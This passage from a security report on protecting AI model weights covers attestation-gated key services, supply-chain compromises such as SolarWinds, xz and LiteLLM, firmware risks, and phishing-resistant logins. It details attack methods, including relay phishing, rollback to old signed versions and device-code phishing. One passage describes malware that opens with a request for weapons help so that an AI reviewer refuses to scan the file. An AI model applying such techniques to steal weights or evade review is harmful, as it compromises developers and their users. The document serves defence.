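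Most of Google's source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author. The build system runs in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds. For each program, it signs a certificate listing the source code, the outside components, the build settings, and the hash of the result.

Each service has a policy stating which code and settings may run under its name. When someone asks Borg to start a program, the controller checks this policy before giving the program an identity certificate, which the program needs to prove to other services what it is. The check applies even to engineers who have permission to run the service, so they can't use that permission to run a private version of it.

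By default, the policy covers settings as well as code. A reviewed program could still leak data if someone changed where it sends its logs, so new settings go through the same review as new code. Changes to the policy itself also go through this review.

The identity certificate should also be short-lived. If it lasts an hour, a program has to pass a new check every hour, and a thief who copies the certificate can use it for at most an hour. In this description, Google Cloud does not say how long its certificates last. Expiry does not remove a weights key that a program already holds in memory, so the developer also has to stop the program.

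### Blocking, watching and emergencies

Binary authorization can block a program that breaks the policy or only report it. Google blocks such programs from starting, then checks at least once a day whether the programs it allowed to start still comply with the current policy. If one doesn't, the system notifies the service's owners.

A daily check is too slow to replace blocking for model weights. A 1 TB file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, so without an output cap, a thief could finish hours before the next check.

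A developer may still need to start in audit-only mode to find out which legitimate programs blocking would break. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google began this way and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically uses audit-only mode just long enough to check the rules. An assessor should ask when blocking will begin, because an audit-only policy can look complete on paper but doesn't block anything.

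Google also lets staff override the block in an emergency, when restoring a service comes first. The engineer must give a reason, and the system saves a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. The version Google sells to cloud customers has a similar override, which Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* calls "breakglass". It lets a program run even though it violates the policy, and records the override in the audit logs.

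This is a reasonable trade for an email service, but an alert is little help once an unapproved program has copied the weights. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the emergency override out of the key service. Staff could then run unreviewed code to restore a website or a billing system, but that code would not receive the key to the weights.

### How an inference server gets the key

The best published example for model weights is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The paper gives a reference design, so it is not evidence that Anthropic runs its models this way.

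In the design, the weights sit in ordinary storage, encrypted with a data key. A second key, held by the key service, encrypts the data key. An inference server then gets access as follows:

1. The server loads a small program into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware records hashes of the program, the operating system and the startup software.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes and the public key.
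3. The program sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
5. The program uses its private key to recover the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory. If the AI chip has its own TEE, the program encrypts the weights again to send them there.

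The temporary key stops a thief who controls the server from reusing a genuine report. The thief can copy the report and send it to the key service, but only the program that made the report has the private key needed to read the reply. This protection fails if the thief can forge reports, as the physical attacks on TEEs described earlier allow.

The key service's policy defines what is approved. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that attestation ties a connection to a particular program, but the operator still has to define which software, models and access rules are acceptable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's confidential inference service, for example, publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing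 instructions the model receives).

The loss of speed is too small to be a serious obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites measurements in which encrypting the path between processor and AI chip slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7 percent and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing.

### Who controls the key service

Anyone who can edit the key service's policy can give themselves access to the weights without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and adds their own account to the policy.

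The developer can put the key service in one of three places:

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easy to set up; may already support attestation | The provider, or a stolen administrator account, can change the policy |
| A machine the developer owns | The cloud provider cannot edit the policy | The developer has to build the service, protect its keys and check reports correctly |
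| Inside the inference system's TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service may have to keep running to preserve its keys |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires the last option, because RAND calls for the key to be created in the TEE and kept there. If the service holds its keys only in memory, a power failure could make the weights unreadable, so the developer would need several such services in different places. Each one is another target for attackers.

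Splitting the key also reduces the damage from one compromised machine. *EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's design for an inference service, divides a decryption key among several key servers. Each server checks the attestation before it releases its share, and no server can rebuild the key alone. EigenAI's key protects customers' requests, but the same method would work for weights.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected until a server needs to load the weights. This gives a thief fewer chances to request a key, but an inference server that restarts unexpectedly may have to wait for someone to reconnect the key service.

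### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature proves who built a program, but it stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the program. Suppose version 12 lets an attacker run their own code, and the developer fixes this in version 13. An attacker who controls a server can still start version 12, wait for it to receive the key that decrypts the weights, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

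To prevent it, the key service has to reject version 12 even though the signature is genuine, so its policy cannot accept everything the build system has signed. The policy should list the exact hashes it accepts or set a minimum version, and staff should remove a flawed version as soon as the replacement works. The same applies to firmware, where AMD's updates against the Fabricked attack help only if the key service rejects machines that report the older firmware.

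The policy needs protection from rollback too, because restoring last month's backup could make version 12 acceptable again. One solution is to number each policy and store the latest number where restoring the backup cannot change it.

Operations staff want old versions because returning to the previous release is often the fastest way to end an outage. The developer can keep one earlier release on the approved list as long as it has no known security flaw. If every approved version has a known flaw, the safe choice is to stop serving the model until a fix is ready.

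### Making secret versions visible

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI requests too large for its phones and computers. It protects users' data rather than model weights, but much of the design would suit both purposes.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server loads a signed list of permitted code when it starts, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. The servers have no remote login or debugger. Apple publishes the hash of every production release in a public log and cannot remove entries without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in that log. Apple also gives outside researchers tools for checking the releases, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

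A developer could keep a similar log inside the company and have the key service reject any program missing from it. An intruder with a stolen signing key would then have to record the malicious program where the security team could see it.

Attestation still requires trust in the hardware vendor or whoever else controls the attestation keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's design, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns those keys. A developer protecting its own weights usually depends instead on a chipmaker's keys, and a state could infiltrate the chipmaker or compel it to help.

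Apple has also had Ernst & Young examine its controls over the system that prepares these servers for use (Apple, *SOC 3*, 2026). Such an examination can test whether a company follows its procedures, but it does not replace a search for flaws in the code.

### Approved code can still leak

Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not whether the code is safe. An approved program might mishandle an unusually long prompt and let the sender take control of the program. The hardware measured the code before the attack, so the attestation report will still look correct.

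The best defense is to have the program do as little as possible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that contains no secrets, works with many models and rarely changes, so that auditors can study it closely. They also advise removing unnecessary outside software and having two parties build the program separately and compare the results, so that an attacker would have to compromise both builds to avoid detection.

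Approved operations that are harmless on their own can leak data when combined. For example, one might copy a block of memory and another might send that block as output. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having the chip's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or combining several operations into one unit that engineers have checked as a whole.

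Requiring approved code is hardest in research. Google exempts some machine-learning development from code review before deployment because researchers change the code too often, and relies on other controls that it does not describe. At an AI developer, research is the work most likely to need direct access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only inference, not training or interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings).

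RAND's lists differ on whether researchers can run free-form code. SL3 allows it within limits, but SL4's rule for trusted execution environments (TEEs) excludes it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans both unsigned code and interactive coding in weight enclaves, so a researcher who wanted to try ten small changes in an afternoon would need ten signed programs.

Until research tools can work within such rules, a developer could keep copies of the weights for research in isolated rooms under separate keys. It should treat each copy as an exception with an owner and an expiry date. Otherwise, temporary permissions will accumulate until unapproved code can read the weights in several places.

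### A test an assessor can run

An assessor can check these controls without risking the real weights. The developer encrypts a dummy file and protects its key with a copy of the policy used for the weights. The assessor then tries to read the file with three programs:

| Program | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An unsigned program | The controller refuses to start it | Binary authorization is in audit-only mode or does not cover this service |
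| An old signed version that the developer has withdrawn | The controller refuses it despite the valid signature | The policy accepts anything the build system ever signed |
| The current program with one changed setting, such as a new log address | The controller refuses it | The policy checks the code but not the settings |

The assessor should then repeat all three attempts by starting the programs directly on a server, bypassing the controller. The programs may run, but the key service should refuse to give any of them the key. The attempt with the changed setting is the most likely to succeed, because the hardware may measure the program file but not settings supplied at launch.

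It is also worth trying to obtain the key once with the emergency override and once with the TEE in debug mode, which lets an operator inspect the program's memory. Both attempts should fail and alert the security team. The assessor should ask the people on duty what they saw rather than accept a log entry as proof that someone noticed.

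## Software and hardware suppliers

A server can pass every attestation check while running code that a stranger wrote. Much of the software on an AI developer's machines comes from open-source volunteers or other companies, and the chips and network cards run built-in software that the developer usually cannot read. SL4 has five rules for these suppliers:

- Devices with access run only applications on an approved list.
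- All software meets Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public standard for building software securely.
- The developer separately checks each program's dependencies, meaning the other software it relies on, and their dependencies in turn.
- All hardware passes a source-code audit, which includes its firmware (the built-in software that runs a device).
- Third parties never get access to the weights or the enclave.

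### Approved applications

An allowlist is a list of approved programs, and the operating system lets only those programs run. It can identify a program by its hash or by the publisher's signature. Signatures are more convenient because updates run without a new review, but a tampered update from a trusted publisher runs too. Hashes block every update until someone reviews it, and the review must be fast enough to meet SL3's deadlines for critical updates.

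Programs that run other code are harder to control. If Python is on the allowlist, it can run any script, including one that nobody has reviewed, so the list also has to cover scripts and libraries.

RAND also lets a developer add an application without a thorough review if "an important business need exists". A company in a hurry could claim such a need for almost any application, so an assessor should read the list of exceptions first.

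### What SLSA Level 3 proves

SLSA is mainly about provenance, a record of which source code and build process produced a program. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels:

- **Level 1:** The record exists, but it is easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the record, so customers can detect changes made after the build.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that its users write. This protects against tampering during the build.

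According to SLSA, forging a Level 3 record requires exploiting a flaw that is "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries", but the states that SL4 is meant to stop are more capable than most.

RAND calls SLSA "far from a guarantee". A program can meet Level 3 while relying on dependencies that don't, so SL4 requires a separate check of every dependency. SLSA's record also shows only how a program was built, so it offers no protection against malicious source code or a dishonest supplier.

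The standard has improved since RAND wrote this. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025, adding separate levels for managing source code. The highest level in SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to protected branches, the versions of the code that a project guards most closely. A supplier that claims "SLSA Level 3" may be referring only to its build process, so a developer should also ask about the source level. The rules for dependencies were still unfinished when version 1.2 came out.

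### SolarWinds: code swapped during the build

SolarWinds makes network-monitoring software called Orion. Hackers from Russia's SVR, the service behind Midnight Blizzard, were in its network by September 2019. In February 2020, they installed a program on the company's build server. When Orion started to compile, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterward.

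Anyone who checked the source code would have found nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the tampered updates as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The group broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, in some cases by forging login tokens. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

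SLSA's *Supply chain threats* says that its higher build levels would have made this attack more difficult. They might not have stopped it, because an intruder who fully controls a build service could make it sign a false record. Comparing two independent builds is a stronger defense, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise for inference servers.

### xz: a maintainer who earned trust

Nearly every Linux system includes xz, a set of compression tools that one volunteer had maintained for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the volunteer was too slow and pressed him to share control. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

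The February and March 2024 releases contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, where reviewers would normally look. On some Linux systems, the remote-login service loads part of xz, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through that service.

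Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and reported the backdoor on March 29, 2024. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly proved who was behind Jia Tan, though many researchers suspected a state because the operators were so patient.

SLSA's build levels would have helped only a little. Building the release directly from the repository would have left out the activating script, but Jia Tan had the authority to add the script to the repository. A rule requiring two reviewers would have been hard to follow in a project with two maintainers, one of whom was the attacker. A developer that relies on small projects like this may have to supply the second reviewer itself.

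### LiteLLM: a lookalike repository

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. Attackers put malware into it twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code before release. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, explain that attackers had compromised Trivy through one of its automated workflows. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes on March 24. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that these versions stole cloud logins and encryption keys and tried to spread across server clusters.

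The attack did serious damage in forty minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that researchers later linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. A list of the packages LiteLLM needs to run would not have included Trivy, so a dependency check has to cover build and security tools too.

LiteLLM then improved its release process. It signed its software images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how an attacker got past these measures:

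1. **May 27:** Staff accidentally published a master key for an internal system. They removed the file but did not revoke the key.
2. **October 10:** The attacker used the key to steal a token with full control of the company's code repositories, and then stole the tokens of two engineers.
3. **October 21:** The attacker turned off the protection on the release code and changed the source repository from "BerriAI/litellm" to "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike.
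4. **The same day:** The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that week so that any two engineers could publish fixes.

The malicious package was available for an hour and 44 minutes. It had passed a two-person approval, and LiteLLM's pipeline had signed the tampered software. However, Help Net Security reports that build records for the software image named the lookalike repository. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends that the customer's system compare the recorded source with the expected one and reject a mismatch. The record protects only customers who make this comparison before installing.

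In both attacks, the malware used files that Python reads at startup, so it could run even if nobody opened LiteLLM. An allowlist that approved Python but did not cover those files would not have stopped the malware.

A developer could have avoided both LiteLLM attacks by waiting a week before installing new versions. The same delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months, or the first malicious xz release, which was public for about five weeks. Developers would also need a faster way to install urgent security fixes, with someone reading the changes first.

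Such attacks have become common. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* counts 473 infected package files from one family of attacks since June 1, 2026. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of the package within about half an hour in November.

### F5: stolen flaws in a genuine product

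A state can benefit from breaking into a supplier even if it doesn't change the supplier's products. On October 15, 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed group had kept long-term access to its systems. F5's BIG-IP devices direct traffic and check logins for many large organizations. The group took some of the BIG-IP source code and details of flaws F5 had not yet disclosed.

F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among them and had found no sign that the group altered its software. CISA still ordered federal agencies that day to find and update their F5 devices. F5 had discovered the intrusion on August 9, but the U.S. Justice Department allowed it to delay the announcement, so customers had no warning for more than two months.

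Provenance checks would not have helped these customers because their devices were genuine. A customer can rarely verify that a supplier is as secure as SL3 requires, even when the supplier is a security company like F5. It is safer to place such devices outside the enclave and design the enclave's controls to work even if an intruder takes over the devices.

### Counting what an inference server depends on

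Inference servers often run vLLM, an open-source program that requires dozens of other packages. One is FastAPI, which handles web requests. According to records on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, FastAPI 0.115.12 directly required three packages in early 2025: Starlette, Pydantic and typing-extensions. Those brought in six more: AnyIO, idna, sniffio, annotated-types, pydantic-core and typing-inspection.

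One line in vLLM's list therefore meant at least ten packages to review, including FastAPI itself. The true number is higher because vLLM requires a larger edition of FastAPI, and because pydantic-core contains compiled code with its own dependencies, which the Python records do not list.

The developer has four options for each package:

| Option | What it would mean for FastAPI | What could still go wrong |
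|---|---|---|
| **Remove** | Handle web requests outside the enclave and pass only simple requests to the model | The replacement code may have flaws of its own |
| **Vendor** (keep a private copy) | Store reviewed source code in the company's repository and choose when to update it | Staff may miss a security fix |
| **Rebuild** | Compile the reviewed source on the company's own SLSA Level 3 system | Malicious source code remains malicious |
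| **Isolate** | Run the package on a machine that never receives the weights | An intruder may get past the barrier between the machines |

Removing FastAPI from the enclave is the best choice, because SL4's fixed-function interface makes a web server beside the weights unnecessary. Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, made the same general argument after the March attack, recommending lean, custom software over long chains of dependencies (The Decoder, *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*, 2026).

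PyTorch, the library that many models run on, is much harder to remove. It has to read the weights, so it cannot run on a separate machine. It also usually comes with Nvidia math libraries whose source code is not public, so a developer cannot review or rebuild them without Nvidia's help. Until Nvidia provides that help, the developer has to rely on the output cap and other controls around the server.

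Reviewing everything this way is unrealistic. The Institute for Progress, a U.S. think tank, says leading AI laboratories may have up to billions of lines of code. It proposes that government agencies help audit the software the industry shares and develop tools for replacing insecure dependencies. A developer should start with the code that can read the weights.

AI reviewers could speed up the work, but attackers have begun to plan for them. The Hades malware that SC Media describes opens with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that an AI model will refuse to analyze the file. Some versions also hide the malicious code in compiled files, where a scan of the Python files would miss it. If an AI reviewer refuses to examine a package, the developer should block it until a person has reviewed it.

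### GPUs, network cards and their firmware

A server's GPU, network card and management controller each run their own firmware. An intruder who replaces this firmware can remain in the server even after staff erase the drives and reinstall the operating system.

RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" in source-code auditing. The GPU holds the weights while the model runs, and the network card handles data leaving the server and can often read the server's memory directly. Both are difficult to audit. IAPS notes that AI chip designs are secret, which makes it hard for independent researchers to study them. The Foundation for American Innovation says customers have little bargaining power because so few companies make this hardware.

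Attackers also target management controllers. AMI's MegaRAC, controller software used by many server makers, had a flaw that let attackers bypass the login. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

Audits have become easier to arrange. Under the SAFE program, run by the industry's Open Compute Project, approved security firms review a vendor's firmware source code and publish a short report with the firmware's hash, which customers can use to check that their machines run the reviewed version. Nvidia has also published the source code for part of its Linux driver, though important firmware on the GPU remains closed. The gap is still large, and the Foundation for American Innovation listed hardware and firmware among its main concerns in February 2026.

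A firmware audit would not reveal a chip altered at the factory or a board changed during delivery. IAPS warns that attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment, and considers components made in China especially risky. IFP wants the U.S. government to trace AI hardware from factory to data center, including shipping routes.

A developer can reduce the risk by picking servers for the enclave at random from a larger stock, so that a supplier cannot know which ones will hold weights. It can also buy the network cards from one company and the hardware that enforces the output cap from another. Data sent by a malicious network card would then still be subject to a cap that the card's maker does not control.

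### Vendor staff with remote access

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the U.S. Defense Department. The engineers were not allowed to log in, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", U.S. citizens with security clearances, who entered the commands for them. Some escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

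Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to spy or cause damage. Still, the escorts were in much the same position as the Bybit staff who approved a transaction they could not properly read.

SL4 bans all third-party access, including escorted sessions in the enclave, but hardware and software vendors still need to help with repairs. The vendor can reproduce the fault on a similar machine that holds no weights, then send written instructions or a repair tool. The developer's engineers review what the vendor sends and use it to make the repair. They also check that diagnostic files contain no weights before sending the files to the vendor. Repairs will take longer, and the developer will need engineers who understand equipment that vendors normally maintain.

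Cloud operators need particular attention because their staff may have remote access that the customer never sees. Before moving weights into a rented enclave, the developer should ask the operator to list every person, subcontractor and automated system that can log in, and where the people work. The developer should then check the accounts on the servers and their management controllers, and remove any that does not match an entry on the list.

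## Phishing-resistant logins and hardware-bound credentials

An intruder can try to trick the owner of any account left on the servers after such a check. Hardware login keys are the usual defense, and RAND counts them as ordinary commercial practice, well below SL4. Even if a company has issued keys to everyone, an intruder can still take over an account, because many systems that accept a key also accept a weaker login method.

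### How a relay site defeats codes and prompts

A relay site sits between an employee and the real login page and passes everything along as it happens:

1. A message sends the employee to a lookalike address, which shows a copy of the real login page.
2. The employee types a password, and the relay immediately enters it on the real site.
3. The real site asks for a second factor, and the relay shows the employee the same request.
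4. The employee responds. The real site returns a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in, and the relay keeps it.

A texted code doesn't prevent phishing, because the employee can type it into a fake login page. A push prompt on a phone fails because the employee is expecting one and approves it. Some prompts ask the employee to enter a number from the login page, but the fake page can relay that number too.

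Attackers can defeat login prompts that people merely approve without using a relay, by sending them repeatedly until someone gives in. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the U.S. standards agency's login rules, no longer accepts such prompts for this reason.

Relaying takes little skill because a free tool called Evilginx automates it. Star Blizzard, a group the British government links to Russia's FSB security service, has used Evilginx.

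### Where the relay fails against WebAuthn

WebAuthn is the browser part of FIDO2, a set of login standards based on cryptographic keys instead of typed secrets. Its third version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became an official web standard in August. At registration, an authenticator (a USB security key, or a chip in a laptop or phone) creates a pair of keys for one website. It keeps the private key, and the site stores the public one. A login then works like this:

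1. The site sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser checks that the page may use keys for the site it names. It records the challenge and the page's true address.
3. The authenticator finds its key for that site and asks the employee for a touch, and usually a PIN or fingerprint.
4. It signs the login data with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

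The signature has the form

signature = Sign(private key, D ‖ SHA-256(C))

where C is the browser's record of the challenge and the address, and SHA-256 reduces it to a short hash. D contains a hash of the site's domain and flags showing whether the employee touched the device and entered a PIN. The symbol ‖ means that the authenticator joins the two before signing.

This protection doesn't depend on the employee noticing a lookalike page. If a relay forwards the real site's challenge, the browser blocks the lookalike page from using the real site's key. If the relay requests a key for its own address, the authenticator has none. Even a signature made on the lookalike page would fail, because it would cover that page's address, and changing the address afterward would invalidate the signature.

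This protection depends on an uncompromised browser, so it does not address malware on the employee's computer. It also depends on the site's name, so a state that can redirect an employee's traffic and obtain a fraudulent certificate for the real name could still relay a login. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued a fraudulent certificate for Google that was then used against people in Iran.

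NIST considers channel binding more secure for this reason. With this method, the signature covers one particular encrypted connection and is invalid on any other. U.S. government smart cards work this way, and a developer could require similar cards for the few systems that give access to the weights.

The new version of WebAuthn lets a site share one passkey (the common name for a WebAuthn login key) across a list of related domains, as PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* explains. An intruder who took over a listed domain could put a relay there. For logins that give access to model weights, the list should be empty, and the server should accept only one exact address.

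### Three properties that people confuse

Vendors use "passkey" and "security key" loosely, so a buyer should ask about three properties separately.

| Property | What it prevents | A login without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Phishing-resistant** | A relay site using the employee's response | A keychain device that displays codes: the secret stays in hardware, but the employee can type the code anywhere |
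| **Hardware-bound** | Software copying the private key to another machine | A passkey that syncs through a cloud account |
| **Attested** | An unapproved device or program passing as an approved key | A security key that an employee bought and registered without any check of the model |

Attestation here means that the authenticator signs its new public key with a private key certified by the manufacturer. The certificate normally identifies the authenticator model, which the company checks against an approved list at registration. Without that check, software that imitates a security key could register.

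Hardware-bound keys can still have flaws. In 2024, the French security firm NinjaLab showed how to clone YubiKey 5 security keys with firmware older than version 5.7. The attacker had to open the key and use about $11,000 of equipment, which is expensive for a criminal but not for a state. Owners cannot update the firmware, so a developer should leave keys with those versions off its approved list.

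### Synced passkeys and device-bound keys

The login volume of NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025), defines three authentication assurance levels (AALs), of which AAL3 is the strictest. For passkeys, the main difference between AAL2 and AAL3 is whether the private key can leave its device. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* allows synced passkeys at AAL2 but not at AAL3.

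| | Synced passkey | Device-bound key |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops relay sites** | Yes | Yes |
| **Highest NIST level** | AAL2 | AAL3, if it meets the other requirements |
| **After a lost device** | The cloud account restores the key | The employee needs a second key or account recovery |
| **Extra risk** | A thief gets into the cloud account, or the employee shares the key | Staff create a weak recovery process to avoid lockouts |
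| **How a server can tell** | The "Backup Eligible" flag is on | The flag is off, and attestation confirms an approved model |

The Backup Eligible flag shows whether a passkey can sync, and the Backup State flag shows whether it has. At registration, a developer should reject any passkey with the Backup Eligible flag set, because it could sync later even if it hasn't yet.

Synced passkeys are a large improvement for ordinary office accounts. But if someone who can copy model weights uses them, the security of the weights depends partly on a cloud account and its recovery process.

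### What happened when companies used them

Google began requiring security keys for all staff in early 2017. In July 2018, it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. This impressive record is self-reported and covers only attacks Google knew about.

A Google study published in 2019 compared login methods on consumer accounts. Texted codes stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. Phone prompts stopped 99 percent of bulk phishing and 90 percent of targeted attacks. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study.

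In July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages linking to a fake login page whose address combined the names of Cloudflare and its login provider. Three entered their passwords, but the attackers could not get in because every login also required a security key. In the same campaign, attackers broke into Twilio, a communications company, and stole nearly 10,000 sets of credentials from more than 130 organizations.

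These attackers were criminals, and a state would look for another route. In November 2023, an intruder reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and source code. Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a government. The intruder used one access token and three service-account credentials that were stolen in another company's breach and that Cloudflare had failed to replace. Those logins did not involve employees' security keys. Microsoft's newer figures on login coverage would not show this kind of gap either.

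### Stealing the session after the login

After login, a site accepts a session cookie instead of asking for the key again, so anyone who copies the cookie can use the account without logging in. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how malware takes existing cookies from a browser or waits for the user to log in to new accounts. In 2021, Storm-0558 similarly captured and reused a Microsoft engineer's token.

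Device-bound sessions make a copied cookie less useful:

1. After login, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and sends the public key to the site.
2. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When it expires, the browser has to sign a new challenge with the private key to get another.

If session cookies expire after ten minutes, an attacker who copies one to another machine can use it for at most ten minutes. Malware that stays on the employee's machine can still use the session there.

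Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a new technology. Rubery says it arrived in Chrome 145 (*Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*), while Ackerman and colleagues say Chrome 146 and promise macOS support in a later release. On May 28, Google turned it on by default for business customers using Chrome on Windows (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Safari and Firefox had not committed to it during Chrome's last trial, which ran until February (Corbado, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*). Each website also has to add support, so updating the browser alone doesn't protect a developer's internal tools.

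Engineers often work from command-line programs, which use access tokens instead of browser cookies. NIST's *Session Management* warns that these tokens may remain valid long after the user has left. DPoP, a 2023 internet standard, ties them to a private key. The developer should choose an implementation that keeps this key in hardware, because malware that steals a token can also copy a key stored in an ordinary file.

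Security teams have to end a stolen session in more than one place because, as NIST points out, the login service and each application manage their sessions separately. Logging the user out of the login service alone may leave the thief logged in to the code repository, so the team needs a tested way to end both sessions.

### Getting the employee to authorize the thief

Some devices, such as printers and smart TVs, have no browser. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 accounts targeted in device code spear-phishing scheme* explains that such a device displays a code, which the user enters on another machine to log the device in. An attacker can request one of these codes and send it to a victim.

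Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had been using device code phishing since August 2024. H-ISAC (2025), the health sector's threat-sharing organization, lists government, defense, IT and energy among the group's targets and reports that Microsoft had medium confidence in a link to Russia. The victim received a fake Teams meeting invitation with a code, entered the code on Microsoft's real login page, and logged in. Microsoft then issued tokens to the attacker's device.

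A security key would not have stopped this, because both the address and the signature were genuine. In mid-February 2025, the group also began using the tokens it had obtained to register its own devices with victims' organizations, which gave it longer-lasting access. A Microsoft director said in a video about the findings that the attacks had succeeded. CyberScoop's *Threat researchers spot ‘device code’ phishing attacks targeting Microsoft accounts* reports that the company did not say how many accounts the attacks affected.

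The remedy is to turn the feature off. TechRadar's *Russian cyberattackers spotted hitting Microsoft Teams with new phishing campaign* lists this first among Microsoft's recommendations, which also include revoking tokens after a suspected attack. No account that can reach the weights needs an exception, though a conference-room screen might.

A Russian campaign in spring 2025 used app-specific passwords, 16-character codes that let old mail programs into a Google account without a second factor. Google and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone posing as a U.S. State Department official wrote to Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia. After a patient exchange of emails, the impostor sent a document explaining how to create such a password and share it, supposedly to join a government platform. Giles shared a password, and the attackers could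 then read his mail.

A developer can block app-specific passwords and the old mail connections that use them. A state may also target a researcher's private mail, and Google's Advanced Protection Program provides the same block for individual accounts.

### Help desks and weaker methods

An attacker can also ask the company to remove the strong login. Clorox alleges in a 2025 lawsuit that during a 2023 attack, its contractor Cognizant gave passwords to a caller and reset his second factor without checking who he was. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, and Cognizant disputes that it was responsible. The attackers were apparently criminals, but a state can make the same phone call, perhaps with a cloned voice. NIST bans voice comparison as a way to verify users. Help-desk staff should therefore have no power to reset logins for people with access to weights.

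Weak alternatives can also appear on the login page. In August 2025, the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a relay that presents itself to the real site as a browser too old to support security keys. The site then offers another method, such as a code, which the relay can capture. Proofpoint had not seen attackers use this technique. It works only if the account has another login method, so the remedy is to delete every alternative. Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the guidelines, likewise states that a system is phishing-resistant only if every login method it accepts is.

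### Enrollment and recovery for people with weight access

RAND's ceilings allow at most 170 people with direct access to the weights. Two keys each at about $50 would cost $17,000, so price is no reason to let staff use their own. A suitable enrollment could go as follows:

1. The security team buys keys in bulk and picks each employee's two at random.
2. The employee comes in person with government identification. Two members of the security team check it and take a photograph and fingerprint for later comparison.
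3. The employee registers both keys and sets PINs. The server checks the attestation and rejects any key that can sync.
4. The team deletes all other login methods, including temporary passwords and recovery addresses.
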